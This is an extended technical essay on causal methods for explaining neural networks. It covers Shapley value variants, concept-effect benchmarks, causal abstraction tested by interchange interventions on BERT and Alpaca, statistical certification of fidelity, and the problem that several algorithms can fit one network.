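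SHAP's designers defined its scores with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is the correct one and warn against "improving" the approximation. They want to measure what the algorithm responds to, so they hold that an input it ignores should score zero.

Their experiments add less support than their argument. They used linear models and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its difference from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for such models. The marginal method's small errors therefore show that the software computes their preferred quantity accurately, but they aren't evidence that this quantity is the right measure of contribution.

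Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, treat the inputs as facts about the world instead of entries on a form. They define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where S is the set of revealed features and the intervention acts on the real features. Setting the postcode to P now means that the applicant lives in P, and her expected income changes if living there affects what people earn. They also split each score into a direct effect and an indirect one that passes through other features. The −6 for postcode is entirely indirect, because the network doesn't read the postcode.

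Heskes and colleagues demonstrate causal Shapley values mainly on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave almost the same explanation for both predictions, crediting mostly temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, and their explanations differed because 13°C is cool for early October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain events, but say user studies still need to confirm that it helps.

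To get causal values, the analyst must supply a partial causal order. If she leaves several features unordered relative to each other, she must also say whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. These choices are easy for seasons and weather but harder for postcode and income. A district with few good jobs could depress incomes, low earners could end up in cheap districts, or family wealth could affect both. All three explanations can produce the same data but give different scores. The version that always reveals causes first is also unstable. Heskes and colleagues describe a network whose two inputs each get a score of ¼. If the analyst declares that one input precedes the other, even with a causal link of zero strength, the scores change to 0 and ½.

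The marginal rule is the better choice for auditing which inputs the network uses, because an auditor can confirm the result by rerunning the network. But a postcode score of zero would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether residents of P fare worse. Those residents average 48 points, compared with 72 for everyone else, and the bank can find this gap by comparing the two averages, without Shapley values.

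### Editing one concept and leaving the rest alone

People seldom ask about a single pixel. They may ask whether the presence of a car makes a network more likely to report a bicycle. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C that is either present or absent as

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

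where I is an image, f is the network and g is the process that turns concepts into images. The definition has to mention g because the network receives only pixels. To measure the effect of a car, somebody must produce the same scene with a car and without one.

The measured effect of a concept can be wrong if the editing program also changes other concepts. Suppose a network detects bicycles perfectly and ignores cars. The editing program learned from street photographs in which the two often appear together, so when it adds a car to an empty street, it also adds a bicycle 30% of the time. The measured effect of cars on the network is then 0.3, although the true effect is 0. Goyal and colleagues explicitly assume that one concept can be changed while all the others stay the same. This is impossible for concepts that exclude each other and hard to achieve for others. For example, to test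 whether a network that recognises doctors relies on gender, we would ideally replace a male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position.

Goyal and colleagues show why the effort is worthwhile with images of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. When they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the network gave the same answer, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method, finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates examples with a concept from examples without it, then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. It gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Because colour and orientation were so strongly correlated, the direction for "green" probably also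 captured "vertical".

For real photographs, Goyal and colleagues generate the pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short code and, in this case, a list of concepts. Because the network learns from the same photographs, it can learn the same correlations. Goyal and colleagues expect it to reduce the confusion between concepts but probably not remove it.

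### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite each one as it would have read if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) had been different. An edit could make the aspect positive, negative or absent. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers checked each edit, and five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter gets four stars, and an edited version that calls the lobster terrible gets two.

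These pairs make it possible to mark an explanation method against a known answer. The researchers run a network on both versions of a review, and the difference in output is the effect of the edit on that network. The method has to estimate the difference without seeing the edited text. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the real differences:

Error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist(real change, estimated change)

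where D is the set of pairs. If the network's rating falls from 4 to 2.5 and the method estimates a fall of 1, the error for that pair is half a star. The benchmark itself compares the network's scores for all five ratings and uses three measures of distance. Most previous comparisons had checked only whether explanation methods agreed with one another, or had used synthetic data.

Abraham and colleagues report that most of the methods they tested could not beat a simple baseline. To estimate what the network would output if the review said the lobster was terrible, the baseline finds another real review with bad food, good ambience and bad service, and uses the network's output on that. The methods tested included TCAV, a version of Shapley values for concepts, and CausaLM, which trains a second version of the language model to ignore a concept. Only CausaLM and one other method tried to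 control for the remaining aspects of the review.

This result counts against the explanation methods and in favor of running the network on suitable examples. The baseline probably does well because it uses the network's actual response to real text with the right content, whereas a method like TCAV extrapolates from a slope.

Covering four aspects of restaurant reviews took 12,790 human edits, and a bank that wanted to test a network on complaint letters would need a new set. A person who edits a review to say the lobster was terrible may also make the review angrier or longer, and the measured effect then includes the influence of those changes.

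### Faces, aircraft and birds

More recent work asks whether a change is enough to alter a decision. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculate the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(ŷ = y′ under do(C = c′) | C = c, ŷ = y)

This is the counterfactual probability that a case with value c and decision y would have received decision y′ if its value had been changed to c′.

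One study measured how grey hair and glasses affect a network that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. For people it called young, grey hair would have changed the label to old with probability 0.318, and glasses with probability 0.002. The probability for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. An average over everyone would have hidden this difference, which a bank or employer using such a network would want to know about.

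The figures depend on the editing program, which was again a network trained on photographs. Bjøru and colleagues note that its images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the change in label. They checked by eye that the program changed only the intended concept.

For a second network, which labelled people as attractive or not, the new scores differed from TCAV's. Among women whom the network labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, yet adding them changed the label with a probability of only 0.034. Both results could hold if arched eyebrows almost always raised the network's attractiveness score, but usually by too little to change the label. That wouldn't explain why *removing* arched eyebrows from women who had them changed the label to attractive more often, with a probability of 0.085. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that TCAV's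 score reflects features correlated with arched eyebrows rather than the eyebrows themselves. Errors by the editing program could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their framework also includes a causal model of the concepts, which raises the same difficulty as postcode and income. In that model, make-up affects whether a nose looks pointed and eyebrows look arched. Adding make-up to young women without it made the network classify them as attractive with probability 0.410 when these knock-on changes were included, and 0.353 when they were not. A large language model set the direction of many of the arrows in the causal model.

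In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to build the desired effects into the network. They keep most of a trained network fixed and replace its final stage with one that works only through named concepts. Each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing to the output. They also add training terms that favor solutions in which the concepts that are present account for the whole output.

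One test used a controller that flies an aircraft in formation. Two of its four concepts, such as "climb" and "lead pursuit", are present at any moment. In an earlier design, the controller identified its concepts with 91% to 98% accuracy, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 50.0% of the measured effect on the controls, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four. Displaying these concepts would usually show the manoeuvre correctly but reveal little about why the controls moved. In the new design, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect.

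Most of that improvement came from the architecture, since the same design without the causal training terms reached 88.1%. In a test on bird photographs without causal training, the concepts present in an image carried 91.3% of the effect, compared with 41.6% in a standard concept-based network. This difference partly follows from the design, because the test switched each concept off in turn, and switching off a vector that already has almost no length can't change much. The method is also sensitive to labeling errors. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the concept labels for the aircraft, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

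One of the training terms conflicts with the usual purpose of a causal model. It penalises any change in the output when somebody switches on an absent concept. This makes the list of present concepts a better account of the current output, but a tester who wants to know what the controller would do if an absent concept became present needs to see that change. The results also describe the new final stage, not the original network. In a driving game, the error in reproducing the target actions was 0.0419 with the new stage, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier design, although both could complete the track. In effect, Rountree and colleagues followed Rudin's advice for part of the network by replacing it with something easier to explain.

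### What the network relies on and what causes the outcome

ACE, the causal concept effect and the probability of sufficiency all measure effects on a network's output, not on what that output is supposed to predict. Grey hair makes the network more likely to classify someone as old, but dyeing a person's hair grey doesn't make them older. Bjøru and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the predicted label and the true attribute, and Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to the effects of concepts within their model.

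The two can differ widely, as in the example of the network that approves every home owner. In that example, half of the applicants have clean repayment records and always repay, while the other half never do.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network rely on home ownership? | Change every form from "not owner" to "owner" | Approvals rise from 0% to 100% |
| Does owning a home make people repay? | Give every applicant a home | Repayment stays at 50% |

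An analyst who ran the first experiment perfectly would report the largest possible effect for a cue that has no influence on repayment. Her answer would be correct, but it would not give the bank a reason to lend to home owners. The second experiment is about people, so even full access to the network can't replace it.

A network can also ignore an input that is relevant to the correct label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a network on artificial sequences in which only the first three entries were relevant to the label. The network was 98.94% accurate, but their method gave the third entry a score of zero. To check this, they replaced each entry with random noise in a million sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times for the first entry, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The score was apparently right about the network, though anyone who expected it to describe the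 data would have thought it was a mistake. The check is not very strong, since noise in even the most influential entry changed only 0.2% of predictions.

CEBaB records how each edit to a review changed its human ratings, so researchers can compare that effect directly with the edit's effect on a network's predicted rating. If a mention of bad food lowers the rating by two stars with human readers but by only half a star with the network, the network gives food too little weight. But the readers rated texts, so the human figure measures how a written complaint affects a reader, not how bad food affects a diner.

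A network doesn't have to rely only on causes. Grey hair is an effect of age, but it helps people guess how old someone is. Fever doesn't cause infection, but doctors would do worse if they ignored it. Home ownership is a bad cue for the bank because its link with repayment varies from town to town. A real cause can be unreliable for the same reason. An income of £28,000, for example, may be enough to repay a loan in a cheap town but too little in an expensive one.

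Causal Shapley values combine facts about the network and facts about the world in a single number, which makes them hard to check. The −6 for postcode comes from the network's 2 points per £1,000 and from the assumption that living in P lowers a person's expected income by £6,000. If living there lowers it by only £3,000, and the rest of the income gap reflects who moves to P, then the score for postcode becomes −3 and the score for income falls from +2 to −1. The bank can confirm the 2 points by rerunning the network, but to choose between £6,000 and £3,000 it would need evidence about how moving affects people's incomes.

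## How closely a causal model can match the network

An analyst can measure the effect of an input using only a network's inputs and outputs. A causal model of what happens between them must also specify intermediate steps, any of which may be wrong. Sceptics object that a model small enough to read must leave out nearly all of a large network, so it can only be an approximation. Most causal models of networks are approximations, and nobody measured how often IBM's surrogate agreed with the networks it stood in for. But the objection carries little weight unless someone specifies how large the error is, for which inputs and interventions, and who measured it.

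### When a simpler model has no error

A causal model can leave out detail without being wrong. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) discuss an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simpler one has variables only for the number of yes votes in each of three groups, such as young single people, and for which side won. If running an advertisement has the same effect on the group totals and the winner in both models, the simpler one is a good guide to the effects of advertising. But it can't predict what happens if someone forces voter 3 to vote yes, because that intervention has no clear counterpart among the totals.

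Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and a simpler causal model when matching interventions on both have matching effects. Formally,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M_L is the network, M_H is the simpler model, u is an input and i is an intervention on the network. The alignment map τ matches parts of the network's activity to variables of the simpler model, while τ_U and ω translate the input and the intervention. An analyst can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the input and intervention first and then run the simpler model. The abstraction is exact if both routes give the same result for every input and intervention that the claim covers.

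Beckers and Halpern define several versions of this relation and expect *constructive* abstraction to be the most useful. In that version, each variable of the simpler model stands for a separate group of variables in the detailed one, and the analyst ignores the rest. The grouping must preserve causal effects. For example, the analyst should not replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

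The one-line model "output := A" is an exact abstraction of the small loan network for every form filled in with zeros and ones. It omits home ownership and both hidden units, so it can't predict what happens when someone switches off unit C, but every prediction it does make for these forms is correct.

### Swapping a sum between two runs

To test an abstraction, researchers need interventions that make sense in both models. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the usual choice of intervention with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The simpler model first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The hypothesis is that the network holds S at some location and uses it to get the answer.

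The test runs the network on (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and on (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. It then performs an interchange intervention, rerunning the first input with the value at the chosen location replaced by the value from the second. The simpler model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself.

The network can add perfectly and still fail this test. The table shows the results for three kinds of location when every digit is equally likely.

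| What the location holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap | Share of all swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, which the network uses | 12 | 100% |
| a + b, which nothing later in the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |
| a + b + c, which the network copies to the output | 15 | 10% |

The last column gives the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simpler model predicts. The two failing locations score above zero because the output matches the prediction by chance when both inputs have the same a + b, or the same c. Geiger and colleagues build a network that contains both failing locations. A classifier trained to read a + b from the unused location would succeed every time, even though overwriting that location doesn't change the network's output.

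Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could test every swap. If all of them matched, and so did the swaps for the location that holds c, we would know without using statistics that the simpler model is an exact abstraction of the network.

Swapping values has an advantage over the IBM team's method of setting them to zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that swaps, which they call interchange interventions, use only values that the variable takes on real inputs. The network may never produce a zero there, so its response to one may reveal little about how it normally works.

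### Average error and worst-case error

Few networks pass every test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore extend the theory to simpler models that match only roughly. They measure the distance between the results of the two routes, which would be zero in an exact abstraction. An analyst can report the largest distance or the expected one:

worst-case error = max d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

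average error = E[d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))]

The maximum covers all the inputs and interventions in the claim. To compute the average, someone must also decide how often each one occurs.

Suppose the adding network stores 8 instead of 18 when a and b are both 9, but is otherwise correct. A swap then fails exactly when the donated sum comes from an input that starts with two nines. This happens 1% of the time, so the IIA is 99%. The average error is 0.1, which seems small for a sum that can reach 27. But the worst-case error is 10, and someone whose inputs all start with two nines would get that error every time.

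The error figure a buyer needs depends on how she plans to use the simpler model. An average is enough for a bank that wants to estimate its total lending to similar applicants. A buyer who wants to explain one applicant's refusal, or rule out a rare but disastrous behaviour, needs a worst-case bound. If nobody can supply one for all inputs, the next best figure is the average error in each group that matters. A separate average for inputs that start with two nines, for example, would have exposed the fault immediately.

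The simpler model matches the network exactly on the 990 inputs that don't start with two nines. Reporting this is more useful than reporting either error figure, because a user can check in advance whether her input is one of the 990.

### The first tests on language models

The early experiments on real networks looked for subsets on which the match was exact. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who owns a pug owns a dog, but negation reverses the inference, so someone who does not own a dog does not own a pug. The simpler model they compared with BERT has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words that differ, and reverses it if the sentences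 contain a negation.

They considered 36 locations in BERT, picked the most promising one after a random trial, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each pair of examples. The largest subset they found in which every swap matched had 98 examples, and others had 63, 47 and 37. Seven million pairs imply roughly 2,600 examples, so the largest subset covers less than 4% of them. Chance doesn't explain these subsets, because if swaps had random effects, the expected number with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million. The search was quick and could easily have missed larger subsets.

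The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used harder sentences, such as the contradictory pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The simpler model was a tree that works out how each pair of matching phrases is related and combines the results. BERT classified 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an older type of network. For each of 14 intermediate variables in the tree, the researchers tested locations in 11 layers of BERT by swapping values among 1,000 examples, or a million ordered pairs. These 154 experiments took an average of more than an hour each.

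For almost every variable, the tree matched BERT exactly on a substantial subset of the examples. The subsets for the older network were much smaller. Geiger and colleagues call this a partial success. The swaps were also far more selective than classifiers that read information from the network's internal values. The classifiers detected the relation between the two sentences' objects (nouns with or without an adjective, such as "odd idea" and "idea") at almost every location tested, while the swaps showed that it made a difference at only a few.

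The researchers picked the examples in these subsets because the swaps between them worked, so the IIA inside each subset is 100% by construction. A user can't tell whether a new sentence belongs to a subset defined only by a list of 98 examples, as they could with a description like "inputs that don't start with two nines". The 98 examples did involve only 13 of the 69 specific words (like "pug") in the dataset, which is a start toward such a description.

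A subset can also look better than it is if most of its swaps shouldn't change the output anyway. To address this, Geiger and colleagues required each subset to contain at least one swap that should change it, but that is a weak requirement for a subset with thousands of pairs.

### Price checks in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that they hadn't trained for the task. They asked it to say yes if an item's cost was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

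They compared four simpler models. All four always give the right answer, so the team could tell them apart only by intervening on their intermediate variables. Those variables are hard to find in Alpaca, where a single unit rarely corresponds to a concept we can name. At each position in the text, each layer produces 4,096 numbers. The team trained a rotation of this space, with 16.8 million parameters of its own, so that a block of the rotated coordinates would represent the variable. They then swapped only that block between runs. In successful cases, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the space.

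Training searched for the rotation with the best score, so a score means little without a floor to compare it with. Wu and colleagues used random rotations to set that floor. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, shows what share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the trained rotation covered.

| Simpler model | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Approximate floor | Distance covered |
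|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Bracket identity | Both limits, stored as one item | 0.72 | 0.60 | 30% |

The two boundary models clearly beat the others. The floor accounts for most of an IIA of 0.72. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest over all the layers and positions tested, from the best of three training runs. The "left boundary" model scores highest but isn't necessarily the best explanation, because it has fewer parts to get wrong and doesn't explain the check on the upper limit.

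The most convincing results come from testing a trained rotation in settings it was not fitted to. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered the two-boundary model's score only from 0.86 to 0.83, as did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The best rotation reached 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer, and fell to 0% in every transfer test.

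The boundary models don't explain Alpaca's mistakes. They give the correct answer to every question, so on ordinary runs they mispredict Alpaca in exactly the 15% of cases where it is wrong, which are the cases a buyer would most like to know about. Wu and colleagues tested the two-boundary model on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong and found an IIA of 0.71. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer, which is plausible but doesn't help anyone predict when it will miss. They also left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50, because Alpaca made too many errors on them, and the 2021 study of BERT had used only examples that BERT got right. These choices are reasonable for researchers who need a behaviour to explain, but they mean that the published scores describe these networks at their best.

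### Replacement models for whole networks

A price check is one narrow behaviour, and people had to propose the four candidate models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do without candidates. They trained a replacement for the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately. The replacement consists of millions of features, few of which are active at once, and people try to name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. With the largest replacement for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original model's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

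Half is much lower than 0.90, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Alpaca had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time, whereas a language model normally chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and guessing would almost never be right. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on about half of prompts can't stand in for it.

The Anthropic team therefore doesn't use the replacement alone to explain a prompt. It measures the replacement's error at each layer and position and adds it back as a correction term. It also copies the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, and the team can draw a graph of how the active features lead to the answer. But the outputs match by construction, because the correction terms absorb the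 replacement's errors. These terms have no interpretation, and the errors can return when someone changes a feature. So the researchers check a graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and report that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement of what they understood, so it isn't meaningful to multiply this figure by the agreement on tokens, which measures something different. The figure gives a buyer some idea of how likely a graph for her prompt is to be worth reading.

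Explaining each model takes so much labour that it would help if an explanation of a small network also held for a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without knowing what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. Then they check whether a variant's internal values resemble those of its own parent more than those of the other network. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if variants are closer to the other network as often as to their parent, and 0 if they are always closer to their parent.

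The researchers first tested congruity on 600 small networks that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All were at least 96% accurate, but the researchers had built them around six different procedures, four that sort the list and two that count. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Among language models completing sentences with the right name, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the families do the task differently. A bank could use such a score to decide whether an analysis of a small model is worth applying to a larger model in the same family, though the score doesn't measure how good the original analysis was.

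### How many tests a score needs

Outside toy examples, nobody can try every swap, so an IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee complains that researchers typically report it as a single number from a few thousand tests, often after adjusting the tests as results come in. His remedy, Certified Interventional Fidelity, first requires the evaluator to specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how often each occurs, and how to score each test from 0 to 1. The evaluator can then use standard statistical methods to put bounds on the average score over that population.

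If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them at random, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 3.689/0.0008, or 4,612 tests. Halving the margin requires four times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so a model with a trillion parameters needs no more tests than the digit adder. With 1,000 tests, the number of questions in Wu and colleagues' set of Alpaca's mistakes, the margin is 0.043.

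An evaluator who checks results as they arrive and stops when she likes them needs a wider margin of error. After 5,000 tests, the margin is 0.019 if she fixed the number of tests beforehand and 0.046 under Asiaee's simplest rule for continuous monitoring. In his experiments, a more complex rule, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

He tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Several procedures shrank its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256. To test each smaller network, he gave every remaining unit a fixed chance of receiving its value from a different image, made matching swaps in the original network, and measured whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

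| How the layer was shrunk | Fidelity, 10% chance of a swap | Fidelity, 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units by a fitted formula | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Each row describes one smaller network on one set of images. An evaluator who swaps about 26 units at a time needs only 64 tests to certify that the network in the first row is at least 90% faithful, but none of the networks comes close to 90% when about 128 units are swapped. Both results are correct, so a score such as "99% faithful" is meaningful only if the evaluator also reports the share of units swapped, such as one in ten. The choice of score also starts to matter when many units are swapped. In one comparison with 50% of units swapped, Asiaee found a fidelity of 0.674 by counting changed answers and 0.578 by measuring changes in the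 predicted probabilities.

These smaller networks are compressed copies with 256 unnamed units, so their scores don't show that a human-readable model could be 99% faithful.

His other experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had identified a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that seem to produce the answer "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored those heads' values from the normal run, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Restoring 13 of the 144 heads recovered 97.2% of that preference on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. Restoring only three heads recovered 96.4%.

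This score is a recovery rate, and a high recovery rate is easier to achieve than a high IIA. The three heads copy a name to the output, so restoring them restores the answer without revealing how the model selects the name. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides cases where a swap overshoots.

Certifying a causal model's average accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures. If the model is wrong about one swap in 10,000, an evaluator who runs 4,612 random tests has a 63% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Asiaee shows how to focus tests on likely failures without biasing the average, but this didn't help much in his trials. Showing that a bad abstraction was less than 70% faithful took a median of 118 tests when sampling was adjusted based on past failures and 88 when it was purely random. He also notes that no number of passed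 tests can establish that the simpler model describes the network's real mechanism.

### Boyle's law and the bank

Defenders of causal models can fairly reply to the charge of approximation that every science relies on it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for every real gas but still extremely useful for understanding and controlling gases. Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern that researchers can describe with one variable for wind over the Pacific and one for sea surface temperature, instead of measurements at thousands of points. The predictions are only roughly right, but forecasters are better off with them.

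A model isn't defective just because it is approximate. But an engineer who uses the ideal gas law knows a lot about its error. For air at room temperature, the error is far below 1% at normal pressure and about 20% at 400 atmospheres. She can read the pressure off a gauge, so she knows before relying on the law whether the error is within her tank's safety margin. Other people have also measured these errors many times, and most of them had no stake in the result.

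Causal models of networks seldom come with any of this. Alpaca's boundary models perhaps come closest, since Wu and colleagues showed that they still hold when the price range changes, text is added or the answer format is different. But nobody has found a counterpart to the pressure gauge, something a user can observe about a question that would show whether Alpaca will follow the model on it. In the faulty adding network, a user can check for two nines at the start of the input, which makes it safe to use an approximation with a worst-case error of 10.

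How much error is tolerable also depends on the decision the causal model informs. Suppose the model predicts that removing the postcode from a credit network's inputs will change 3% of the network's decisions, and its average error on this kind of intervention is one percentage point. That is accurate enough if the bank would go ahead with any figure below 10%, but not if it has promised its regulator to stay below 3.5%. An error measured by swapping hidden values wouldn't help in either case, because the bank needs to know the effect of deleting an input.

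In all the studies above, the people who proposed the simpler model or the measure also ran the tests and chose the inputs, interventions and locations, as is normal in research. For a purchase, it would be better if the bank or someone it hires chose the inputs and interventions after the seller had committed to a causal model, and then ran a number of tests fixed in advance. Running 4,612 tests, each requiring a few runs of the network, takes a trivial amount of computation. The evaluator does need access to the network's internal values, because someone who can only submit loan forms and read the scores can't perform any swaps.

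## Whether passing the tests shows the real mechanism

Suppose a seller commits to a causal model of its network, the bank's evaluator runs 4,612 random swaps, and every output matches the model's prediction. The bank knows that the network and the causal model agree on swaps of that kind, but a causal model that describes a different mechanism might have passed too. The swaps may also have put the network into states that it never enters when it processes a real loan form. If so, the results provide little evidence of how the network works in use.

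### Three algorithms that fit one network

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, in a single step. Its hidden layer holds three numbers: a, b and the total t = a + b + c. The output copies t and does not use the other two. An analyst proposes that the network first adds a and b, then adds c. No part of the network holds a + b, so on any ordinary reading she is wrong.

She can still get a perfect score. The test passes the hidden values through an alignment map, replaces one of the resulting coordinates with its value from another run, and converts the result back into hidden values. Suppose her map computes S, the sum of the first two hidden numbers, and R = t − S. Converting back then sets t to S + R. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and swaps in S from a run on (4, 9, 5). S becomes 13, R stays at 3, and the network outputs 16, as her algorithm predicts. This works for every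 pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

Two rival algorithms do equally well with maps of their own:

| Proposed first step | Value swapped in from (4, 9, 5) | Value kept from (1, 2, 3) | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 13 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| b + c | 14 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| a + c | 9 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

The three algorithms contradict one another about what the network computes first, and the network computes none of the three partial sums. The alignment map performs the second addition when it converts the coordinates back.

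A critic might set the first two hidden numbers to zero and point out that the output doesn't change, although losing a + b should make the answer wrong. The analyst can correctly reply that this edit changes R as well as S in her coordinates, so her algorithm also predicts an unchanged output. Once she has fixed the map, no edit to this layer can refute her. But the network has no part that both holds the sum and affects the answer, which is what anyone would expect on hearing that "the network first adds a and b".

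Restricting the map helps here. In their study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations of the hidden values, and with any rotation, each of the three algorithms fails at least one swap. For example, a block that stands for a + b would have to exclude t to keep the donor's c out of the output, and swapping the block would then change nothing.

Real networks raise the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Sun and Toneva conclude that neither of the usual research strategies leads to a unique answer. Researchers who propose an algorithm and look for it in the network may find that others fit as well. Those who isolate a set of components and then interpret them may find that another set reproduces the same behaviour, for example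 when a network has two duplicate filters and needs only one.

### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the trick with the adding network is general. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
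- No two inputs produce the same values in any hidden layer, so the network loses no information about its input on the way.
- In every layer, some setting of the hidden values produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

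Under the first two assumptions, the hidden values uniquely identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from them, run the proposed algorithm on it and write each variable's value into a separate coordinate. The spare units carry the remaining information forward. After a swap, the new coordinates determine what the algorithm would output. The third assumption guarantees that some setting of the hidden values makes the network produce that output, and the map converts the coordinates into such a setting. The proof repeats this layer by layer. The resulting map is close to a lookup table, and the score is 100% whichever algorithm the analyst started with.

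These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights, if the arithmetic is exact, but they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some networks.

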